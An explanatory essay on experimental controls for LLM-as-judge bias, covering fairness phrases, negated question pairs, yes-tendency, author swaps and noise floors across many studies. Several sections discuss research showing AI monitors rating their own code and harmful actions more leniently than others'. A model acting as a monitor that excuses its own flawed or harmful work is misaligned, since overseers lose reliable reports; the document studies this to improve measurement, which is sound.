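A direct test of the fairness phrase would score the same patches under all four combinations in the invented example. Comparing the two baselines shows whether the phrase makes the judge stricter, and comparing the difference in the first row with the difference in the last shows whether the phrase reduces self-attribution bias. The second comparison needs more data because it subtracts one difference from another. If each difference varies independently between patches with a standard deviation of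 1 point, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point change in the bias requires about 400 patches, compared with about 200 for a 0.2-point shift in scores.

### Naming a bias is a stronger intervention

Yin and colleagues tested bias-aware prompting, which warns the judge by naming and describing a bias. For authority bias, they told the model that judges tend to favour answers with academic references, that fake citations don't make an answer more correct, and that a casual answer may still be right. Accuracy rose from 0.788 to 0.906 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.510 to 0.748 for Gemma 4 26B. The effect was usually much smaller for the other biases. The table gives the change from the standard prompt in percentage points.

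| Bias named in the warning | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | +11.8 | +11.6 | +23.8 |
| Bandwagon | +1.4 | +0.6 | +5.6 |
| Confidence | 0.0 | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| Sentiment | +4.4 | −0.2 | +2.3 |
| Position | −1.8 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| Verbosity | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Formatting | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The standard prompt already contained a general instruction to avoid bias and be objective, so the first row is not evidence that asking a judge to be fair makes it fairer. With that instruction, Gemma 4 scored 0.510, close to what it would get by guessing between two answers, which means a large authority bias remained. Whether the instruction had any effect is unknown, because there was no condition without it.

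The named warning is also an instruction to rely less on citations, not only to be fair. In this benchmark, the wrong answer always has the fake citations and the right answer is plain, so a judge that always chose the plainer answer would score 100%. The rise in accuracy shows that the judges relied less on citations, but it can't show whether they became unfairly suspicious of them. Testing that would require some items in which the correct answer has the references.

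The warnings differ from the standard prompt in length and sometimes in task. The authority instructions are more than 100 words long and replace two rules totaling about 30 words. For position bias, the judge is told in the printed standard prompt to decide which answer is factually correct, but in the warning version to assess first how closely each answer follows the instruction and then how helpful it is.

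This makes the position row hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6's consistency fell from 0.874 to 0.856 under the warning, while the other two judges became more consistent. Claude's fall would fit overcorrection, since the warning describes a preference for the first answer, but the change of task could also have contributed. The fall is smaller than its standard error of about 2.2 points, if we treat the two conditions as separate samples. By contrast, Claude's 11.8-point gain on authority bias is more than five times its standard error.

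The sentiment test best separates the effect of warning about a specific bias from that of a general call for objectivity, because both prompts say that the selection should be objective and free from bias. The second also warns about positive and emotionally appealing language and includes a line about the order of the options. With the second prompt, Claude gained 4.4 points, about twice the standard error, and the changes for the other two judges were within sampling error. So a specific warning can help more than a general call alone, but for sentiment the extra benefit was small and depended on the judge.

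The self-critique results in the same study show a similar pattern. Averaged over the seven biases, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 3.1 points when it checked its verdict for a named bias and 1.8 when it checked for "any systematic bias". Yin and colleagues describe the general check as nearly as effective, but its average gain was just over half as large. Reviewing the verdict a second time may also help by itself, so the 1.8 points don't measure the effect of adding a few words about fairness to an ordinary judge prompt.

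A study of self-attribution can test whether the general instruction "judge this fairly" is harmless. "Do not favour your own work" names the bias under study, so it belongs in a test of remedies. If used as a baseline phrase, it would also tell the judge what the experiment is about.

### Criteria for a neutral phrase

These results suggest some conditions that a baseline phrase should meet before anyone spends money on testing it:

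- It leaves the task and the information about the item unchanged. The judge should apply the same criteria and learn nothing new about the item's history.
- It names no author, since even an anonymous other-model label can lower scores.
- It contains no praise or suspicion, whether of the item ("finished", "unverified") or of the judge ("don't be biased").
- It mentions no stakes. A judge that reads "this patch will run in a hospital" has a good reason to be more cautious.
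- It has about the same length as the phrase it replaces and stands in the same place in the prompt.

The table below applies them to five candidates. The comparison phrase, "you wrote this patch", comes just before a request to rate the patch, and the request is the same in every version.

| Baseline phrase | Same task and information | No author | No praise or suspicion | No stakes | Similar length and position |
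|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Another model wrote this" | No, it adds the source | No | Uncertain, depends on what the judge expects of other models | Yes | Yes |
| "Objectively judge this" | No, it adds a way of judging | Yes | Uncertain, may imply that the judge is biased | Yes | Yes |
| "Judge this fairly" | No, and "fairly" has two meanings | Yes | Uncertain, may imply that the judge is biased | Yes | Yes |
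| "Here is a proposed patch" | Nearly, but it adds that the patch is only a proposal | Yes | Uncertain, "proposed" may suggest doubt | Nearly, a proposal awaits a decision | Yes |
| No phrase | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, one sentence shorter |

None of the five meets every condition. The unlabeled proposal and the bare prompt come closest, and deleting "proposed" would fix the proposal. The resulting "Here is a patch" has four words, like "you wrote this patch", and adds no information that the judge can't already see.

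The two fairness phrases fail as controls mainly because they give the judge an instruction, while the comparison phrase states a fact. An experimenter who wants a fairness instruction in the prompt, perhaps because the judge will have one in real use, can include it in both conditions and replace the comparison phrase with "here is a patch" in the baseline. The measured bias then applies to a judge with that instruction.

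Even "here is a patch" needs testing against the bare prompt, using the same judge as the experiment. Brucks and Toubia added another harmless-looking sentence, about randomised order and labels, and it reversed Llama 3.1's preference.

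## Asking the same question in positive and negative form

An author label gives a judge new information and a fairness phrase gives it a new instruction, so either may be a reason for a different verdict. Hwang and colleagues tested wording without adding such a reason. They asked judges whether an item had a certain property and, in a separate prompt, whether it lacked that property. The prompts never mentioned an author, and the correct answer to one question determines the correct answer to the other.

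| Task | Positive form | Negative form | "Yes" to the positive form is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness of an answer | "truthful" | "not truthful" | Favourable |
| Grammar of a text | "grammatically correct" | "grammatically incorrect" | Favourable |
| Toxicity of a text | "toxic" | "non-toxic" | Unfavourable |
| Jailbreak detection (did a model help with a prohibited goal?) | Did the response "provide" concrete guidance? | Did it "avoid" such guidance? | Unfavourable |

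The 14 judges were four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5), six Qwen2.5 models and four Llama 3 models. None is newer than August 2025. Each judge had to reason step by step, give a one-sentence rationale and finish with "Yes" or "No", and only that last word counted.

The jailbreak questions are the least exact opposites of the four pairs. A judge could reasonably say that a response that wanders off topic neither provided guidance nor "avoided" providing it, and so answer no to both questions without contradicting itself. Each pair also uses a different kind of negation, so a difference between tasks could come from the task or from the negation.

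### Inconsistency and the tendency to say yes

Each item gets two answers, which can combine in four ways. Let p(yes, no) be the share of items with a yes to the positive form and a no to the negative form, and so on. Inconsistency is the share of items on which the judge gives the same word twice:

inconsistency = p(yes, yes) + p(no, no)

The yes-tendency is the average share of yes answers over both forms, minus one half:

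yes-tendency = ½ × (yes share, positive form + yes share, negative form) − 0.5

The one half comes from logic. A consistent judge says yes exactly once per item, whether the collection is full of toxic texts or has none. Substituting the four shares into the formula gives a simpler version:

yes-tendency = ½ × (p(yes, yes) − p(no, no))

So only contradictions contribute to the yes-tendency, which can never exceed half the inconsistency. Here are two invented judges given the same ten texts.

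| Answers to "toxic?" and "non-toxic?" | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no | 3 | 3 |
| No, yes | 3 | 3 |
| Yes, yes | 4 | 2 |
| No, no | 0 | 2 |
| Inconsistency | 40% | 40% |
| Yes-tendency | +0.2 | 0 |

Both judges give contradictory answers on four texts. Judge A answers yes for seven texts under each form, which gives ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) − 0.5 = +0.2. Judge B answers yes for five under each form, which gives 0.

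### How often the judges contradicted themselves

Average inconsistency was 5.69% for GPT-5-mini, 5.77% for GPT-5 and 66.29% for Llama 3.2 1B. Because the yes-tendency is at most half the inconsistency, the two GPT-5 models can't lean toward yes or no by more than about 0.03.

Llama 3.2 1B had a yes-tendency of +0.19. If both averages weight the tasks alike, it answered yes to both questions on about 52% of items and no to both on about 14%. Fair coin flips would give the same answer twice on only half the items, split evenly between yes and no, so randomness alone explains this judge's answers poorly. Few people would choose such a small model as a judge.

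Even the more consistent judges sometimes gave incompatible reasons. When a response outlined a video game glorifying violence against civilians, GPT-5 answered yes to both forms of the jailbreak question. It justified one answer by citing the response's specific design elements and the other by calling the description generic.

Hwang and colleagues repeated identical prompts to measure the noise floor, but only for GPT-5-mini. Over three runs, 0.8% of its decisions disagreed. If that figure counts every item without a unanimous verdict, two runs chosen at random would disagree on about 0.5% of items, because a single dissenting answer puts two of the three pairs of runs in disagreement. Either figure is far below 5.69%, so the rewording clearly mattered for this judge.

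GPT-5-mini was also one of the most consistent judges, and its noise floor may not hold for the other 13. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, flip rates for GPT-4o-mini ran from 0% to 46% depending on the question. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, were more thorough. They simulated sampling noise separately for each of 16 models, and every model's answers moved more between four framings of a moral dilemma than noise would explain. (Two of their framings changed more than the polarity, so this doesn't isolate negation.)

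### Do model families have a lean?

Hwang and colleagues argue that the pattern isn't a random artifact, because model families lean in consistent directions. Their evidence is mixed. Some Qwen models lean toward "yes" and others toward "no", and Qwen2.5 3B has the strongest lean toward "no" of any judge in the experiment. Even if each judge were equally likely to lean either way, all four judges in a family would lean the same way one time in eight.

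If one judge answers yes to both forms of a question far more often than it answers no to both, over many items, chance is an unlikely cause, even without comparing model families. But each task used only one wording of the positive form and one of the negative, so the lean toward yes could still depend on those particular words.

A comparison with Elkins and Chun suggests that the lean depends on the set-up. They asked models whether they agreed with statements such as "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store". Their signed measure, the sum of the two agreement rates minus 1, is twice the yes-tendency. Across four small open-weight models, including Llama 3.2 1B, it averaged −0.54, which is a yes-tendency of −0.27. For Llama 3.2 1B alone, the measure had an absolute value of 0.68, and it must be negative to fit that average. The model therefore leaned toward disagreement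 by 0.34, whereas it leaned toward yes by 0.19 on Hwang and colleagues' questions.

The two studies differ in several ways. Elkins and Chun's models answered "agree" or "disagree", and gave the verdict before the reasoning. Also, "should" and "should not" can both be false, since an action may be permissible without being required. But human coders found only one such judgment in 198 responses, so this hardly explains the difference in results. Whatever the cause, it isn't safe to generalise that Llama 3.2 1B answers yes too often.

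The examples in a prompt can also bias the judge. Ahmad (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, kept the judged answers fixed and changed only the balance of yes and no verdicts in the worked examples shown to the judge. Examples skewed toward acceptance raised the acceptance rate by about 30 percentage points on one video question-answering benchmark and 20 on another. Examples skewed toward rejection produced no matching drop.

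### The lean depends on what counts as neutral

Hwang and colleagues measure a judge's lean from the point where the judge would be consistent. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, instead uses a question with two named options, such as "Valid" or "Void", as the neutral reference. He gave five models questions about legal texts and concluded that, in English, they lean toward answering no. His published counts also include matching "Do you agree" and "Do you disagree" questions, so readers can use them to calculate a yes-tendency around one half.

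| Model | Yes to "Do you agree…?" | Yes to "Do you disagree…?" | Yes-tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +0.13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +0.10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | +0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −0.01 |

Four of the five models now lean toward "yes", and GPT-4o has almost no lean. One reason for the reversal is that Braun compares the number of "no" answers to "Do you disagree…?" with the number of neutral answers choosing option B, but a "no" to that question means option A. Compared with neutral answers choosing option A, "no" answers became less common for all five models.

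Every model chose the verdict corresponding to option A less often under both yes/no forms than when the question named both options. This could reflect a bias against that verdict under the yes/no forms, or a bias in the neutral question towards the option it listed first.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the verdict in a yes/no answer from the word "yes" or "no" and from that word's position in the list of options. Flipping a question once can't show which of the three changed the answer. Hwang and colleagues' prompts always listed the options as "Yes or No", so a lean toward "yes" could also be a lean toward the first option. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) separated the verdict from the word by having "Yes" mean positive sentiment in one condition and "No" mean it in another. The models leaned toward negative verdicts and, separately,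 toward the word "No".

### Why a steady lean does more damage

Suppose an experimenter asks a hypothetical Judge A only "Is this text toxic?" and it labels 70% of the texts toxic. If the question had been "Is this text non-toxic?", the same judge would have labeled 30% toxic. Judge B labels 50% toxic with either question, even though it contradicts itself just as often. Some of Judge B's errors label non-toxic texts toxic and others do the reverse, so they cancel in the total, while Judge A's errors on each question all go in the same direction. Adding more texts would reduce the uncertainty around both judges' estimates but would not correct Judge A's bias.

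Survey researchers know this problem from human respondents who tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, found 28 survey studies that asked about a conspiratorial or false claim, and 27 of them used agree–disagree, yes–no or true–false questions. When agreeing means endorsing the false claim, these studies can overestimate how many people believe it.

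In an experiment on self-attribution, a judge's steady lean toward yes or no mostly cancels if both conditions ask the same question, but not if one condition asks whether the patch is correct and the other asks whether it is incorrect. Suppose half of the patches are correct, attribution has no effect, and the judge has a yes-tendency of 0.19 under both forms. Asked "Is your patch correct?", it approves 69% of the patches. Asked "Is this patch incorrect?", it says yes to 69% and so approves only 31%. An experimenter who used these questions as the two conditions would report a 38-point bias in favour of the judge's own work, even though the change in question form caused the whole difference.

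Unsystematic contradictions matter too, because they can hide a bias. If a random 20% of answers flip in both conditions, a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 12 on average, because some of the extra approvals in one condition become rejections and some of the extra rejections in the other become approvals. These flips don't favor either condition, so they don't create a bias on average.

### What averaging over both forms removes

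The usual remedy is to ask both forms and convert the answers to the same verdict before averaging. For toxicity, the experimenter averages the share of yes answers to "toxic?" and the share of no answers to "non-toxic?":

estimated toxic share = p(yes, no) + ½ × (p(yes, yes) + p(no, no))

Counting each contradictory item as half toxic removes Judge A's lean. Its estimate becomes 0.3 + ½ × 0.4 = 50%, midway between its 70% and 30%.

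Averaging the two forms removes the lean completely only if it is equally strong in both. Suppose the lean adds b₁ to the yes share in the positive form and b₂ in the negative form. The yes-tendency is then (b₁ + b₂)/2, while the error left in the averaged estimate is (b₁ − b₂)/2. If b₁ is 5 points and b₂ is 25, perhaps because the judge often overlooks the "non-", the average is 10 points too low. The positive form alone would have been only 5 points too high. The experimenter can't calculate this error from the yes-tendency and needs some items with known answers to estimate it.

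Averaging the two forms also doesn't remove any effect they share. In Braun's English data, GPT-4o chose the verdict corresponding to option A in 42% of answers to the "agree" question and 43% of answers to the "disagree" question, but in 63% of answers when the question named the options. Option A is correct for about half of the items in the two largest English tasks, so neither the 63% rate nor the 42–43% rate is an obvious reference point.

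The average can also make a useless judge look balanced. A judge that answers yes to everything gets an estimated toxic share of 50% for any collection of texts. It also gets half the answers right on a balanced set of questions, which is why *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports the lower of a model's accuracies on yes-items and no-items instead of their mean. The judge scores zero on that measure. *DeFrame* (2026) found a related problem in tests of social bias, where existing remedies often improved the average score across framings without closing the gap between them. Experimenters should therefore publish the results for each form alongside the average.

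Averaging the two answers helps little with a single decision. A judge that answers yes to both "Is this patch safe?" and "Is this patch unsafe?" has given no usable verdict, and a developer would have to send the patch to another reviewer.

Khullar and colleagues' study of self-attribution roughly balances positive and negative questions. Self-attribution raised correctness ratings for patches and lowered harmfulness ratings for insecure code. A general tendency to give high numbers could explain only the first result, while leniency toward the judge's own work explains both.

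## Keeping the wording fixed and changing the author

The result of asking a question in two forms still depends on the words the experimenter picked. Some controls avoid the need for a neutral phrase by keeping the prompts fixed and changing who produced the item. If a self-attribution prompt raises scores only because its wording sounds more lenient, it should raise them as much for other models' work as for the judge's own.

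### The judge's own patches and other models' patches

Khullar and colleagues made this comparison in their study of AI monitors. Judges rated on-policy items, which they had generated themselves, and off-policy items from other models, under both the baseline and the self-attribution format. Let a and a′ be the attribution effects on the judge's own patches and on other models' patches, with u and v again standing for the effects of the other words in the self-attribution prompt and of the baseline's words. Leaving noise aside,

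gap for the judge's own patches = a + u − v

gap for other models' patches = a′ + u − v

difference between the gaps = a − a′

Both u and v cancel, so this control also removes quirks of the self-attribution prompt, which rotating baseline phrases does not do. Statisticians call such a result an interaction because the effect of one factor (the format) depends on another (the author).

For code, the gap was largest when the judge and the author were the same model, and it often vanished when they differed. If a′ is zero or positive, u − v can't be positive, so the self-attribution wording isn't generally more lenient. Baseline ratings were also mostly the same for the judge's own code and other code, although ordinary self-preference should have shown up there too.

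The AUROC figures for code correctness, 0.99 off-policy against 0.89 and 0.92 on-policy, show the same pattern but are harder to interpret. The running text gives these as Claude Sonnet 4's results, but the caption of the figure it cites describes GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code. In that comparison the judge differs while the author stays the same, so Claude might just be the better judge. The on-policy baseline of 0.99 makes this less likely, since it suggests that the on-policy judge could tell the patches apart when the format didn't imply authorship.

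Two other passages leave doubt about how fixed the wording was. An appendix describes the judge in the cross-model runs as "told the output was generated by a different model". If the prompt contained that label, the label may be why the leniency vanished. The main text instead describes placing other models' patches in the judge's own turn, as the argument requires. The methods section also rules out same-turn results for off-policy items, partly because reasoning models don't allow that kind of prefilling, yet the paper reports some. The previous-turn comparison is therefore safer to rely on.

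### Wording effects that depend on the item

The subtraction removes a wording effect only if the effect is the same for every item. Suppose the self-attribution prompt adds a point to borderline patches and nothing to patches that are plainly good or bad. If most of a judge's own patches are borderline and most of the others are not, the gap will appear mainly for its own patches, even though authorship doesn't affect the scores.

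A full grid, in which every model judges every model's patches, deals with much of this. In a comment on the study, alignment researcher Gabriel Wu suggested averaging the suspicion scores two models give when judging themselves and comparing that with the average when they judge each other. The same calculation works for the gaps between formats. Here are invented gaps for two models, M and N.

| Judge | Gap on patches by M | Gap on patches by N |
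|---|---|---|
| M | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| N | 0.9 | 1.6 |

The self-judging average is 1.55 and the cross-judging average is 0.75, so the surplus is 0.8. Each judge and each author appears once in each average, so if the wording tends to inflate scores for M's patches, or if N responds strongly to the wording as a judge, the effect adds equally to both averages and cancels. Khullar and colleagues show grids of this kind for code and for stories about moral dilemmas, and the larger gaps are mostly on the diagonal, where models judge themselves.

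The grid can't remove a wording effect that depends on the match between judge and item. For example, the previous-turn prompt might make any judge more lenient toward code that is easy for it to follow, and each model's own code might be the easiest for it. That would produce the same diagonal without the judge treating the code as its own. This distinction matters for the claim that models recognise their own work, but it hardly matters to a developer choosing a monitor, because the monitor is too lenient either way.

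Other evidence bears on that claim only indirectly. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can tell an original assistant turn from one the experimenters had replaced with text from another source. Every model saw the same conversations, taken from existing datasets, so the original turns weren't the tested models' own. The test can therefore show that a model notices a replaced turn, but not that it recognises its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80 over 2,772 items. Models that only had to continue an altered conversation almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did so unprompted. A judge may therefore recognise that a prefilled patch isn't its own without saying so in its answer. If it does, a′ is close to zero and the difference between the gaps captures the whole attribution effect. If it accepts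 the patch as its own, the difference understates the effect.

In some settings, judgments of off-policy items shifted too. For example, Khullar and colleagues found meaningful shifts in a set of 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails, in which all the actions were off-policy. Because the set has no on-policy version to compare, those shifts could come from attribution or from wording. They also left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action, so the remaining cases overrepresent judges that accepted the framing.

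### Seeing the same text twice

Another commenter asked how much of the leniency comes from having the rated content in the context twice. In the printed code-correctness prompts, the patch appears only once in each format, and the previous-turn request refers to "the above patch". Repetition can't explain those results if the experiment used the prompts as printed. But the methods section describes the patch as "resurfaced" in the later turn, which could mean that other settings included a second copy.

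Repetition is also part of the format, so it should affect other models' patches as much as the judge's own. In related work on factual questions, Kumaran and colleagues found that showing Gemma 3 12B an earlier answer made it less likely to change its answer only when the prompt presented the earlier one as its own.

In the multiple-choice setting, the judge does see the same options twice, since it rates them before and after choosing. A second rating could rise through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer already on the page, which is why Khullar and colleagues count only the additional gain for the model's own choice:

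selective gain = gain of the model's own choice − average gain of the other options when filled in as the choice

Suppose the model's own choice gains 1.5 points and each other option gains 0.5 when the experimenters fill it in. Anchoring can account for 0.5 of the 1.5 points, and the remaining 1.0 is specific to the model's choice. If all the options gained 1.5, there would be no evidence of self-attribution bias.

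The options differ in quality, though. A model usually picks the option it rates as most likely to be correct, and keeping a low rating for a wrong option is reasonable even if the prompt presents that option as the model's choice. The 1,000 unanswerable questions help with this problem because none of their options is correct. On ordinary questions, a fairer comparison would use two wrong answers.

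### Votes for wrong answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, looked at pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and another model's was right. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer 86% of the time on MATH500, a set of maths problems, and 73% of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The researchers call this harmful self-preference. But a judge that couldn't solve a problem may also fail to recognise a correct solution, regardless of who wrote the wrong one.

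Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add the missing comparison. They find another model that also got the question wrong, put its answer in place of the judge's, and ask the judge to compare it with the same correct answer. The prompt stays the same and names no author. For each question,

surplus = probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for another model's wrong answer

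They average over both orders of the answers, and over all the substitutes if there are several. They then use a paired t-test to check whether the mean surplus is above zero. On open-ended tasks, where no answer is strictly wrong, an answer counts as inferior if other LLMs preferred the one it was compared with.

The table shows some of their results in percentages. The middle column follows from the other two.

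| Judge and task | Votes for own inferior answer | Votes for another model's inferior answer | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH500 | 30.6 | 35.7 | −5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5 | 35.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers on MMLU about a third of the time, but did the same for everyone else's. Llama 3.3 70B has a real surplus. So does Qwen2.5-72B, although its MATH500 result rests on only 20 questions. (Its 54.1% is well below Chen and colleagues' 86%, perhaps because Roytburg and colleagues average vote probabilities instead of counting final verdicts.)

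GPT-4's negative surplus is less convincing evidence of modesty because its substitutes were newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The summaries had all lost to the same reference summary, but some may have lost narrowly and others badly, so matching them on the outcome doesn't guarantee equal quality.

Keeping the wording fixed removes the need for a neutral phrase, but the experimenter still has to choose a suitable substitute author, and that choice can matter even for questions with definite answers. When Roytburg and colleagues kept only substitutes that had made the same error as the judge, Llama 3.3 70B's average surplus across maths, knowledge and code rose from 4.4 to 13.5 points, while Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 12.8 to 7.9.

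### What the 51% and the 89.6% measure

The study covers 37,448 queries, nine datasets and 16 models, none of them current frontier models. In its main result, only 51% of earlier findings remain statistically significant. The conference abstract gives this figure as 51% of "examples", but the summary table suggests that the unit is one judge on one dataset. By that count, 28 of 54 results (52%) have a p-value below 0.05.

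Losing significance doesn't mean that a bias has disappeared. Qwen2.5-7B's surplus of 9.4 points on MATH500 just missed significance (p = 0.051, from 29 questions), but it was larger than many of the significant results.

Descriptions of the other headline figure, 89.6%, vary. In the January 2026 abstract, Roytburg and colleagues present it as a possible reduction in measurement error. The full paper describes it as the average share of measured self-preference that evaluator uncertainty explains. On the conference page for *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, the abstract describes the significant results as "covering" 89.6% of self-preference probability mass, while the lay summary reports no sign of true self-preference in 89.6% of instances. The lay summary's version can't be right if about half the results remain significant.

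For each judge and dataset, the summary table lists the relative fall in the vote share for the judge's own inferior answers once the share for the substitutes is subtracted. These falls average 89.5% over the 50 results outside news summarisation and 93.5% over all 54. So the 89.6% figure is almost certainly the average relative fall, as the full paper describes it, with news summarisation excluded.

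On average, judges in those 50 results voted for their own inferior answer 38.8% of the time and for another model's inferior answer 34.0% of the time, a difference of 4.8 points. The 89.6% figure seems dramatic partly because the original measure counted every wrong vote for the judge's own answer as self-preference, and even a judge that guessed would cast such votes half the time. Whatever causes the wrong verdicts, a developer who relies on these judges still gets them.

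### Where each control is blind

Rewording the prompt would not have exposed this problem, because the questions would have been just as hard for Chen and colleagues' judges under any neutral phrase. To measure how often a judge errs when it has no answer of its own to favour, the experiment has to replace the judge's wrong answers with another author's.

Changing the author, however, can't show whether a bias depends on one particular prompt. Every cell in Khullar and colleagues' grids uses the same few formats. If "Now rate the correctness of the above patch" produced a large surplus on the diagonal and an equivalent request produced a small one, the grids wouldn't show the difference.

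An interaction test can also miss a real bias. In Chae and colleagues' labeled experiment, "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than "another language model" whether or not the judge had made the selection, and the interaction was close to zero. A judge that believes the label will favour anything that carries it, so a real response to stated authorship would produce this pattern. Under the logic of the on-policy comparison, the same pattern would look like a quirk of wording, because the effect is just as large for other models' work. Distinguishing the two explanations requires other labels with the same meaning, such as "the set you chose" and "the set another AI chose".

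## A procedure for telling an artifact from a bias

Rewording the prompt and changing the author expose different problems, so an experiment that does only one leaves another explanation open. Most of the studies discussed so far used some controls and omitted others.

| Study | What changed | What stayed fixed | Blind condition | Identical prompts repeated | Several wordings on both sides | Change of author |
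|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | Layout implying authorship, baseline phrase, stated author | Item and rubric | Yes | None described | Baseline side only | Yes |
| Chae and colleagues | Author label | Set of story ingredients | Yes, with a shorter prompt | Three runs each | No | Yes |
| Germani and Spitale | Named source | Statement | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Haverals and Martin | "Human" and "AI" labels | Pair of texts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Labels swapped between two authors |
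| Yin and colleagues | Whose verdict the critic reviews | Verdict, answers and instruction | No | None reported | No | No |
| Hwang and colleagues | Positive or negative question | Item | Throughout | For one judge of 14 | No | No |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Author of the wrong answer | Prompt and correct answer | Throughout | Vote probabilities instead | No | Yes |

Each control appears somewhere in the table, but no study has all of them. The control most often missing is varied wording. Only Haverals and Martin tried several versions of both labels, and they studied labels for human and AI authors, not for a judge's own work.

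Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a judge rates a code patch higher when the prompt says that the judge wrote it. The following steps fill the gaps:

1. Run some prompts twice without changing them, to measure the noise floor.
2. Include a blind condition and a placebo sentence that names no author.
3. Write several wordings for both conditions before looking at any scores.
4. Try every wording on the judge's own patches and on other models' patches.
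5. Decide in advance how small a difference counts as minor.
6. Publish the scores for every wording.

### Changes that should do nothing

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, built the noise floor into a test of 15 judges, eight of which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They added cues that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as a fake citation, and also sent each of the 972 original prompts twice. For most cues, their measure of bias is

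excess = share of verdicts that change when the cue is added − share that change when the original prompt runs again

If adding a citation changes 12% of verdicts and rerunning the same prompt changes 9%, the difference is 3 percentage points. This difference can slightly understate the citation's effect, because a random flip sometimes undoes a flip that the citation caused.

Their significance test starts from the assumption that the cue has no effect. The altered prompt is then just another repeat, so it shouldn't matter which answer is labeled the repeat and which the altered one. A program randomly swaps these labels within each item and recalculates the excess, repeating this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an excess at least as large as the real one, in either direction. The whole procedure needs only one extra call per original prompt.

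The excess counts changes in both directions, so it can't distinguish leniency from instability. If "you wrote this patch" turned 10% of approvals into rejections and the same number of rejections into approvals, the excess could be large while the approval rate stayed the same. An experimenter studying leniency also needs the average signed change. Lukassen and colleagues calculate this average for the judges that return probabilities and compare it with how far the probability moves on a plain repeat.

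The study also uses a placebo in one test, where a note gives one of the two responses an identity, such as "female" or "refugee". The control note says "software engineer", which shows the effect of adding any note. The experimenters attach each note to each response in turn to see whether it helps or hurts that response. "Software engineer" is probably harmless in a role-play question, but some questions are about code, where it could make an answer seem more credible. A placebo has to suit the items, and "Here is a patch" would work for the patches.

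Similar controls predate most work on LLM judges. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave survey questions to nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. They altered the questions in five ways known to shift people's answers, such as opening with "Wouldn't you agree". They also made three kinds of change that don't shift people's answers: occasional typos, swapped letters, and words with their inner letters scrambled. They collected 50 answers to each version of a question and measured the effects of both the biasing and the harmless changes on the same answer options.

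All nine models changed their answers significantly under at least some of the harmless alterations. Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern of biases, but harmless alterations also shifted its answers on three of the five bias types. Without the control, its shifts would have looked like human response biases. Chat models trained on human feedback tended to react more strongly to the harmless alterations than the base models, which is a concern because developers normally use chat models as judges.

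These models are very old, and scrambled letters also make a question harder to read, so a significant reaction to the scrambling doesn't prove that a bias is an artifact. The experimenter should compare the size of that reaction with the size of the shift attributed to the bias. For an author label, a placebo sentence is a closer comparison than a typo.

### What counts as another wording

Two prompts belong in the same sample of wordings only if they measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires them to share the task or rubric, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method.

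On MMLU, one of his own five prompts failed this requirement. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran on until they hit the length limit. Accuracy under the other four prompts ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. If he had kept the fifth prompt and marked the cut-off responses wrong, the share of the variance in estimated accuracy due to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%. It would then have been a mistake to call the model highly sensitive to wording, because the increase came from the missing format instruction.

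By this standard, the three phrases that Khullar and colleagues rotated aren't draws from one collection, and their average has no clear meaning even if all three give similar scores. A better set keeps the same contrast and changes the sentence around it:

| Self-label | Other-label |
|---|---|
| "You wrote this patch." | "Another model wrote this patch." |
| "This patch is your own work." | "This patch is another model's work." |
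| "The patch below came from you." | "The patch below came from another model." |

The blind and placebo conditions then show which side of the contrast changes the score. To compare the self-label directly with a prompt that names no author, the experimenter needs a set of wordings for that baseline too, such as "Here is a patch" and "The patch is below".

The sentences should also differ in more than one way. Feng and colleagues used 48 prompts from four families, which varied the vocabulary, the sentence structure, the connections between parts of the text, and the order of clauses. An experimenter who only swaps synonyms may find little variation and conclude that wording is unimportant.

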